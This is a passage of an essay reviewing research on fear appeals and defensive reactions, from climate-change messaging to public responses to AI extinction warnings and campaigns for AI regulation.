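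Defensive responses also differ in how closely they are associated with inaction. Among Moussaoui and colleagues' participants, those who avoided thinking about the subject had clearly weaker intentions to change their habits (−0.42). Intentions were not significantly weaker among those who scored high on denial (0.03) or those who consoled themselves (−0.09). A patient who refuses to think about skin cancer may forget to buy sunscreen, while one who complains that the doctor exaggerated has at least thought about the risk.

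Some defensive responses may even help. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Blondé and Girandola in which a more frightening message led to more negative attitudes towards the risky behaviour. People who saw it also became more likely to think they were safer than others, and this optimism accounted statistically for the change in attitude. Perhaps a smoker who decides "that won't happen to me" feels calm enough to agree that smoking is a terrible idea. But this is a single experiment, and it measured attitudes rather than smoking.

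Evidence about later behaviour is scarce. The best may come from Cho, Thrasher and colleagues, who found that smokers who felt angrier when they looked at cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit. Roberto and colleagues had the data to test whether students who called the information exaggerated in April kept less distance over the following month, but they do not report this because their model links later behaviour only to intentions.

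*When Visual Communication Backfires* found that images people saw as threatening their freedom provoked more reactance, and that images that provoked more reactance were rated less effective (a standardised coefficient of −0.59). People who reacted more strongly also gave lower ratings than other people did (−0.49). These ratings measure viewers' opinions of the messages, so they don't show that hostility makes messages fail. Someone who is angry at a picture will naturally say that it is a bad one, and the ratings therefore amount to a second measure of derogation.

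### What people think of the sender

The studies contain very little about source derogation. Roberto and colleagues define message derogation as criticism of a message or its source, but their statements concern "the information provided about the coronavirus online", which had millions of sources. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages* counts attacks on a source in the same category as disputes about the facts.

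Even researchers interested in the sender often ask people about the message instead. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* tested messages with different emotional appeals and attributed sources, but measured threats to freedom by asking people whether they agreed that "The message tried to manipulate me". Sherman and Kunda did ask about the prestige of the institutions behind their caffeine article, but they varied whether the news was bad for the reader, not whether the reader could do anything about it.

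None of these studies estimates how much low efficacy changes people's opinion of whoever issued the warning. The small correlation of −0.11 between efficacy and defensive responses cannot be used as that estimate, because it may come entirely from people who avoided the subject or disputed the facts.

People may also derogate a source for reasons that have little to do with managing fear. If a dermatologist tells a patient that skin cancer kills and then ends the appointment, the patient may justifiably call the doctor incompetent or callous. This patient believes the warning and is angry about the missing advice.

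An experiment could separate this complaint from fear control by having someone other than the doctor supply the remedy. Half of the frightened patients would learn about sunscreen from a pharmacist on the way out, and all of them would then rate the doctor's competence and honesty. If patients criticize the doctor to relieve their fear, the pharmacist's advice should raise their ratings. If they resent the doctor for leaving them without help, the advice should make no difference, or even lower the ratings, because they would now know how easily the doctor could have mentioned sunscreen.

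## What changes when no one can remove the danger alone?

Most fear-appeal experiments concern habits that one person can change, such as smoking, and their results may not apply to dangers that only groups can avert, such as climate change or nuclear war. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it whatever other people do. A family that gives up flying emits less carbon, but its climate will still depend almost entirely on what billions of other people and their governments do.

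In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) gave 59,440 people in 63 countries the chance to plant trees by doing a tedious number-screening task. Together, the participants earned 333,333 trees, which should absorb about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year once fully grown. That is 168 kilograms per participant, and offsets the energy use of only 1,260 American homes.

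People sign petitions, join marches and give money to fight climate change. If efficacy in Rogers's formula means the difference one person's action makes, their motivation should be close to zero, however severe they think the threat is. Some of them act out of duty or to be with others, but many presumably believe that people can reduce the threat by acting together (collective efficacy).

Collective efficacy depends on several judgements. Suppose a campaign asks people to sign a petition for a carbon tax. One reader thinks there is a 50% chance that enough people will sign, a 40% chance that the government will then pass the tax, and an 80% chance that the tax will work if it passes. For this reader, the campaign's chance of success is:

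0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16

If an economist convinces the reader that the tax is certain to work, this figure rises only to 0.20. Evidence that governments have given in to similar petitions could raise it much further, because the reader's biggest doubt is about the government.

Smokers often know that quitting works but doubt that they can do it. With collective dangers, people often doubt the remedy instead. Almost anyone can sign a petition, but few people are sure that it will achieve anything. But a reader who is certain that the campaign will succeed may leave the signing to others. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, cite evidence that people feel helpless and worry about free riding when campaigners present climate solutions as a matter of individual action.

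Denying a danger also does a person less harm when the danger is collective. A patient who wrongly decides that the risk of skin cancer is exaggerated may die of it, whereas a voter who makes the same mistake about climate change will live in almost the same climate either way. People might therefore deny collective dangers more readily than personal ones, even if they are no more afraid of them.

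Environmental fear appeals had an average effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behaviour in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis, compared with 0.18 for all fear appeals that did not mention whether the remedy works. Low collective efficacy could explain the difference. But environmental messages also tend to describe harm to other people or in the distant future, and either could make them less persuasive.

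### Dire warnings with and without solutions

Troy, Norman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can you picture it* that media messages about climate change are often negative and depict dire consequences. Hart and Feldman found in a 2014 analysis that American network television news tended to cover the effects of climate change and the possible responses separately. A viewer could easily hear about the threat one evening and miss the report about remedies the next.

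The best-known experiment on leaving out the remedy is in Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon* (2011). They expected the reaction to depend on how strongly people believe that the world is just. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, they asked 97 Berkeley students how far they agreed with statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". The students then read a news article that opened with facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology that could reduce carbon emissions.

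Students with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about climate change after the apocalyptic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. The ending made no such difference to students whose belief was weak. Feinberg and Willer argue that some people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. A warning that climate change will ruin innocent people's lives contradicts that view, and they can keep the view by deciding the warning is wrong.

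This explanation differs from Witte's, although both predict that a missing remedy will lead to denial. In Witte's model, a terrified student with no remedy should reject the warning whatever they think about justice, whereas in Feinberg and Willer's even a fairly calm student might reject it because it conflicts with a belief they value. The hopeful ending also required nothing of the students, who could trust engineers to solve the problem without feeling able to help themselves. The experiment therefore bears more on trust in other people's remedies than on self-efficacy.

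The second experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 volunteers from 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half had sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half had sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched the same two alarming videos about climate change. Afterwards, the first group was 29% more sceptical than the second. Since the videos were the same for everyone, the experiment can't show whether a remedy would have helped.

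With about 22 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect size (d) is about 0.85 or more. Few messages have effects that large, so a significant result from such a small sample is likely to be an overestimate or a fluke. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, acknowledged that the original studies were underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

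*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Feinberg and Willer also worked on, reports five replication studies with 3,216 people. It found limited evidence that three other highly cited strategies persuade people. I would treat the 2011 result as a plausible hypothesis rather than an established fact.

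Experiments in which fear seemed to help have had similar trouble. In 2018, Skurka and three colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change could raise perceived risk and intentions to engage in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, then repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. The main effects did not reappear, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*.

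### A message of doom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect small effects. They tested 11 ways of communicating about climate change, including a doom-laden message meant to induce negative emotions, against a control group that read a passage from a literary text. They then measured people's belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share information on social media, and how many trees they planted through the number-screening task.

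The doom-laden message raised willingness to share a post by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention. The post said that cutting out meat and dairy for two meals out of three could reduce food-related emissions by 60%, so people who had just read about catastrophe were more willing than others to pass on a remedy. This doesn't look like defensive avoidance, though sharing a post takes little effort and may have been a way to express alarm.

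On average, the message did not reduce support for climate policy, but it did seem to reduce tree planting. Writing a letter to a child about protecting the planet also seemed to reduce planting, although it raised policy support more than any other intervention. The drop after the message could mean that frightened people gave up, but some participants had probably just run out of patience, because the interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest to complete. Adjusting for time removed some of the negative effects but not all of them.

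Most participants already believed in climate change (the average rating was about 86 out of 100), so the study's average results mainly reflect believers' reactions. Among climate sceptics, the doom-laden message lowered support for policy, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). This is the study's clearest sign of a backfire, but Witte's model doesn't explain it well, because someone who doubts the danger is real should not be frightened enough to need fear control. Sceptics may instead have resented what they saw as manipulation. The researchers also had to estimate how sceptical participants were before seeing the messages, because they had not measured it directly.

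The experiment did not test the doom-laden message with a remedy, so it cannot show how much a remedy would have changed any of these reactions. It does suggest that alarm can affect different outcomes differently.

Stronger language may make little difference. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. The first described scientists' agreement that humans are causing climate change, and the second added their agreement that it is a crisis. The messages corrected misperceptions about the consensus equally well (d = 0.47 for the first), and the word "crisis" neither helped nor did any apparent harm.

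### Showing that groups can succeed

Goldwert and colleagues provide better evidence on collective efficacy. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 short interventions or to a control video about tying knots. One intervention described successful campaigns, including the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group that helped advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act. It also told people that acting could make them happier and bring them closer to others, and asked them to write about such experiences.

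This intervention was the most consistently effective. On a scale from 0 to 100, it raised public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters and committing to join a march, by 10 points (d = 0.30), and political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives, by 6 points (d = 0.16). In exploratory analyses, most of the effect appeared to come from stronger beliefs about efficacy. In follow-up experiments, however, the efficacy material and the emotional material each worked less well alone than the two did together.

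Another intervention paired a threat with possible solutions. It warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts, stressed that the poor would suffer most, and asked whether action would make the world fairer. It was less effective than the intervention about successful campaigns. The threat may have been redundant for people who had heard it many times, or it may have weakened their confidence. But the texts also differed in how well they showed that groups can succeed, since a real campaign that influenced a law is better evidence of this than a question about fairness. To isolate the effect of the threat, researchers would have to test the account of the Sunrise Movement with and without the same frightening passage.

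Many of the outcomes were commitments rather than actions, and the effects may not have lasted. When Goldwert and colleagues contacted people again after two weeks, only about a quarter responded, and they detected no remaining differences between the groups. Voelkel and colleagues also had difficulty changing behavior when they tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

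Describing a good outcome isn't always enough to make people believe in it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one in which most of the public had supported climate policy and one in which most had rejected it. Some parents read a factual report, while others read letters from a fictional person living in each future. In one condition, the letters were written as if by their own child. The letters had no detectable effect on support for policy or on donations. In exploratory analyses, they made the good future seem less likely.

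If that last result is real, a moving story about collective success can lower people's confidence that it will happen. The parents may have found the happy letter too good to be true. But the analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios, and more of them remained in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the groups may have differed in ways other than what they read.

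### When people dislike the remedy

Most of the messages that Goldwert and colleagues tested had little effect on Republicans. This may be because Republicans dislike the usual remedies for climate change, such as taxes and regulation. If so, telling them more about those remedies could make them less willing to accept that there is a problem.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) describes one of the environmental experiments. Participants read that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, along with a proposed solution. When the solution was a carbon tax or other government regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When the solution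 relied on the free market, such as through green technology innovation, 55% did. The type of solution made no difference to Democrats. Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

The crime study found a similar reaction among people on the left. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that liberals worried more about violent intruders when told that gun control would reduce such violence than when told that it would increase it. This suggests that solution aversion is not peculiar to conservatives or to climate change.

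Solution aversion is a problem for the simple advice that every warning should include a remedy. A Republican might agree that a carbon tax would reduce emissions very effectively. On Witte's scale, that would count as high response efficacy and should make denial less likely, but in Campbell and Kay's experiment, the tax made denial more likely. The Namibian woman who feared that HIV medicine would make her an outcast faced a similar conflict, but she was rejecting a treatment, whereas the Republicans were rejecting the claim that the problem existed.

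Collective remedies seem especially likely to provoke this reaction because people cannot opt out of them. A patient who hates sunscreen can skip it and still believe the dermatologist, but a driver who hates carbon taxes will have to pay them if enough other people believe the climate scientists, and so has a reason to dispute the science in public. Reactance may also play a part, since a tax or a ban limits people's freedom.

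Some of the disbelief may also be reasonable. If climate warnings always come with a demand for more regulation, someone who distrusts regulators might suspect that the people issuing them wanted the regulation first and found the danger later. A free-market solution could make the same warning more believable by removing that suspicion. Campbell and Kay argue instead that people work backwards from a conclusion they want. An experimenter could test the two explanations by having a known opponent of regulation reluctantly recommend a tax. People who doubt the warning because they suspect its source should then believe it, while people who doubt it because they don't want to pay should still resist.

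Feinberg and Willer's hopeful ending offered technological innovation, which hardly anyone opposes. The students who read it may have become less sceptical because this remedy required no sacrifice from them. An article that ended with petrol rationing might have made them more sceptical.

It is uncertain how much solution aversion matters outside such experiments. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, whose team included Campbell and Kay, the messages worked about equally well on both sides of American politics. This counts against the broader idea that messages must suit their audience's ideology, although a message about scientific consensus does not test solution aversion, because it contains no remedy. The safest conclusion for campaigners is that a remedy must be acceptable as well as effective, and that offering several may avoid tying the danger to one side's politics.

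### Does the prospect of death change the reaction?

Nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios threaten mass death, and some psychologists think that reminders of death have a special effect on how people respond to warnings. According to terror management theory, people are anxious because they know they will die, and they control this anxiety partly by maintaining their self-esteem. A reminder of death should therefore make them more eager to feel good about themselves, sometimes in ways that endanger them. For example, a patient who feels attractive with a tan might spend more time in the sun after hearing that skin cancer kills.

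Tannenbaum and colleagues derived three predictions about fear appeals from the theory. Mentioning death should make a message more effective if it recommends something that raises self-esteem, such as dieting, and less effective if it asks people to give up something that raises their self-esteem. Mentioning death should also help more when researchers measure the outcome after a delay, because in the theory people first push thoughts of death out of their minds and only later, without being aware of it, start trying to improve their self-esteem.

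Tannenbaum and colleagues had plenty of data, since 89 of the 248 samples in their meta-analysis involved messages that mentioned death, but they found no support for any of the three predictions. This is fairly strong evidence that mentioning death in a health warning does not change its average effect in the way the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because a comparison between whole messages would miss differences such as whether a person takes pride in having a tan.

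In *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, Hunt and Shehryar (2022) took individual differences into account when they compared Witte's model with the terror management health model, which applies terror management theory to health decisions. Their fear appeals threatened people with arrest, serious injury or death if they did not comply. When the threat was arrest or injury, Witte's model predicted how persuasive the messages were. When the threat was death, ego involvement, meaning how closely the behaviour was tied to people's sense of themselves, predicted persuasiveness better than danger control and fear control did.

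Since participants were equally afraid, the difference can't be due to death being more frightening. If the result holds up, adding a remedy to a deadly warning may not be enough for people who take pride in the risky behaviour. But the result comes from a single persuasion experiment, and the much larger meta-analysis found no sign of the effects that terror management theory predicts.

Neither study involved a danger that would kill everyone. According to terror management theory, people draw comfort from things that will outlast them, such as their children, their country or their religion. A nuclear war could destroy many of these too, so a warning about one might make people more defensive than a warning about only their own death. It might also give them more reason to act, since they would be protecting more than themselves.

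Some evidence suggests that expecting the end of the world does not make people passive. UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now* reports on a study in which people who believed the world would end soon were more supportive of extreme action against current threats. But Billet, one of the researchers, thinks dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Both could be true if people differ in whether they believe anything can still be done.

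## How do people react to AI extinction warnings, and does an available action matter?

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction differ widely in how much they tell the public about preventing it. If a warning offers no remedy, Witte's model predicts that the people it frightens will avoid the subject or attack the message. If a warning does offer a remedy, the model explains hostility only when people think the remedy won't work.

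### What the warnings ask people to do

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Its signatories asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They argued that a pause could work because society had halted other risky technologies, such as human cloning.

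The letter is therefore a warning with a remedy that only a few companies and governments can carry out. The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request concerned "a very small pool". The signatories wanted only a signature from everyone else, and the letter has 31,810 signatures.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, said in a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no policy or request to the public. The organisers may have left out a remedy on purpose, since they wrote in a preamble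 that they wanted to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but people who saw only the sentence would have missed this claim about collective efficacy.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The title implies a remedy (nobody builds it), but it also implies that the remedy fails if a single company or country breaks the ban. A reader who expects someone to break it could finish the book with a very high perceived threat and almost no perceived efficacy, despite having read a concrete proposal.

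Recent campaigns ask ordinary people for more. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The campaign group ControlAI tells readers in *How You Can Help* that "we can prevent extinction if we act now", and offers a tool for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes. It also says that most politicians don't know about the risk, which gives readers some reason to think that a letter would make a difference. More than 15,000 people have contacted their representatives, according to ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members*.

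PauseAI US, which wants an indefinite global pause, cites research in the invitation to its *Nationwide Action Workshop* that even a handful of letters to a congressional office can have an impact. The organisations behind the two 2023 texts now offer tools for contacting legislators too. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* is a two-step form for writing to representatives. Anyone who fills in the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* form gets a ready-made message, which the institute sends for them.

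The claim that AI extinction warnings lack efficacy is therefore right about the 2023 statement, half right about the pause letter and wrong about the current campaigns. But many people never visit a campaign page, and they may hear on the news that a scientist thinks AI could kill everyone without hearing what they can do about it.

Even people who find the forms may doubt that writing will help, as with the petition for a carbon tax, and an international ban has more ways to fail than a national tax. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that enough people will write, a 40% chance that Congress will then ban superintelligence, a 30% chance that other countries will follow, and an 80% chance that a worldwide ban would hold. For this reader, the campaign's chance of success is:

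0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048

A quicker form could raise the first number, and evidence that letters influence Congress could raise the second. Neither would affect the reader's biggest doubt, which is about other countries.

### Do people think regulation would work?

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people want AI regulated. In a late 2025 poll of 1,928 British adults, described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that AI products should stay off the market until they are proven safe, even if this slows things down. Almost three-quarters supported restricting or banning some uses of AI on ethical or social grounds, even if those uses bring economic benefits.

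Someone can want a law and still doubt that companies will obey it, so support for a law doesn't measure belief in its efficacy. A 2026 survey of British adults in Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* comes closer to measuring efficacy beliefs. In it, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but only 10% were confident in voluntary measures. Most respondents would presumably have little faith in the pause letter's first request, that companies stop voluntarily.

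Focus groups give a better idea of what people doubt. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the research firm's discussions with Americans about six AI policies. Some liberals feared that companies would break the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men also worried that nothing would stop China if the United States restrained itself.

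Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, and participants of both kinds were receptive to the specific policies despite their doubts. People can evidently doubt a remedy without rejecting it, let alone the warning that comes with it. They may think a law with a modest chance of working is still worth passing.

### Are people frightened?

Fear control requires fear, and many people say the danger from AI is real. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. The 63% might feel hopeless, or they might be predicting what will happen if nobody intervenes.

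The article asks why people who believe the warnings carry on as before, including by using chatbots. Of those who had tried chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Continuing to use them may not be avoidance, since one person giving them up makes almost no difference to whether a company builds a dangerous system.

People can also consider extinction likely without being frightened. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated that 22% of American adults thought extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their everyday lives. These figures predate three years of rapid progress in AI, and worry may have grown since. But if they are roughly right, many people who hear extinction warnings have little fear to control, and we don't need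 a theory of fear to explain why they don't act.

### A fearful article and a hopeful one

In a survey experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger came fairly close to testing whether a remedy matters. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from the risks to those efforts.

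The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect on perceived risk, but the fear it aroused raised perceived risk by more than the lower credibility reduced it.

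Roniger then asked whether people would support a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the one that approves drugs. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles were not significant. Its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, and each of these accounted statistically for part of their support. People who felt more fear also supported regulation more.

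The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Support for a pause rose with readers' fear and fell with their hope. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also slightly more inclined than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it over the next six months, which is the opposite of defensive avoidance.

None of this suggests that a frightening article without a remedy backfires. But the survey questions described a regulator and a pause, so people who had just read about losing control of AI could support the first solution they were offered. To test how people react when they see no remedy, Roniger would have had to measure their reactions before suggesting one.

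Witte would have recommended the mixed article, since it combined a threat with efforts to reduce it, but it did not produce the most support for either regulation or the pause. Perhaps its hopeful ending calmed people enough to make a pause seem unnecessary. If so, reassurance that experts are already dealing with a danger may work differently from a remedy that people can help to carry out. For example, a patient who hears that researchers are making great progress on skin cancer may feel less need for sunscreen.

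The lower credibility of the fearful article is the only result that resembles message derogation. Frightened readers may have dismissed the article to feel better. They may also have noticed that it was one-sided, since it omitted all the work on reducing AI risk. Roniger found that fear raised perceived risk while low credibility reduced it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers successfully calmed themselves by disbelieving the article.

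Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect", citing too many tests, too few firm hypotheses and uncertainty over which analyses to use. Each tone was represented by only one article, so any other difference between the texts could also explain the results. The finding about efficacy is especially tentative because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not people's beliefs about whether regulation would work. People who already favoured regulation may have said it would work because they favoured it.

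### Do extinction warnings provoke denial?

A larger set of experiments found that people take in a warning that comes without a remedy. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

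Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. Participants worried more about biased decisions and job losses than about future catastrophes, whichever headlines they saw. Headlines about catastrophe did make them more afraid of it, though. If people typically responded to such headlines with denial, their concern about catastrophe should have stayed the same or fallen.

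That result is evidence against denial being the usual reaction, but a headline is a mild stimulus. Some participants may also have found the headlines ridiculous even though the average rose. Someone who worries more about losing a job than about extinction isn't derogating anybody, because people can take two dangers seriously and still think one is more pressing.

A much longer and blunter warning also raised concern, among people who had chosen to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.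 The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most:

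| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% had agreed with the same sentence from the Center for AI Safety's statement.

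The attendees had chosen to spend a weekday evening hearing about the risk of human extinction, so they are not typical of the public. There was no control group, and some may have given higher numbers because they had just listened to an hour of argument. The survey is also least informative about people who rejected the message, because anyone who left in disgust would be missing from the matched responses. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not complete a second one that Kestin and Soares could match to it.

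Kestin and Soares compare the audience with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their average was 16.2%. Someone who calls the book's title an exaggeration may therefore be close to the typical researcher in that survey. The title and the estimates don't strictly contradict each other, since the title concerns what happens if someone builds superintelligence, while the estimates also cover futures in which nobody does. Still, a calm and well-informed person could find the title overblown and also think that a 5% chance of extinction calls for drastic action.

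### Why extinction comes last in message tests

It is easier to persuade people that a danger exists than to get them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

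The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. People saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3), alongside different messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

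This method ranks messages but can't show how well any of them works. Suppose 12% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 11% after reading about children, 10% after reading about extinction, and 5% after reading nothing. The extinction message would rank last even though it doubled the share of people who signed. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a group that read nothing, so they could not have detected such an effect.

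The method provides even less evidence about derogation. Participants had to choose one of every four messages as the least compelling, even if they believed all four. They might have chosen the extinction message because they thought it was a lie, or because they believed it but cared more about their children.

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless predict that most of the public will actively dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because reminders of death make people defensive. This is terror management theory, which did badly in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis of fear appeals. It also fits poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' own results, in which messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though both concern mass death. Focus group participants discussing the danger to children also repeatedly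 brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

Their other explanations fit better. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of runaway AI feels unrealistic, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Both could make extinction seem implausible or remote even to people who aren't frightened.

Efficacy could also explain the ranking, since a parent can take away a phone but can't stop a company from building superintelligence. The results on jobs make this less convincing. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The messages about jobs still ranked first. So a message can be compelling even when people don't have a political remedy in mind.

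A single message can also lower a theme's average. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Each theme had only three messages, so different wording might have raised or lowered extinction's score, but its low rank across so many groups makes a complete reversal unlikely.

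Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, used a stronger design. In its funding proposal on Manifund, it described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it, and planned to measure real actions as well as intentions. In its March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how willing they were to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

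The petition shows that people will act when given an easy way to do so, but not that extinction warnings would have persuaded them if paired with a better remedy. Everyone in the trial could sign, whichever harm they had read about, so a missing opportunity to act can't explain why extinction warnings did worse than warnings about environmental harms. People may still have thought that a petition was more likely to restrain data centres than to prevent extinction, and ruling that out would require a measure of that belief.

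Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but that anger may not have been reactance. A reader angry at a company for polluting a river has someone to oppose and a reason to sign. Extinction warnings may work poorly partly because extinction lies in the future and nobody has caused it yet. If so, readers were unmoved rather than terrified, and showing them who is making extinction more likely would help more than telling them it is preventable.

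### "Fearmongering" until there was an example

Engagious recorded a reaction much closer to derogation, but it later faded. The firm held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script while they listened to it.

The firm's script covered present problems, then catastrophic risks, then six policies: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

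They were much less willing to believe in the catastrophe itself. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious reports that participants in this round saw the future dangers as conjecture and "implausible cases of fearmongering".

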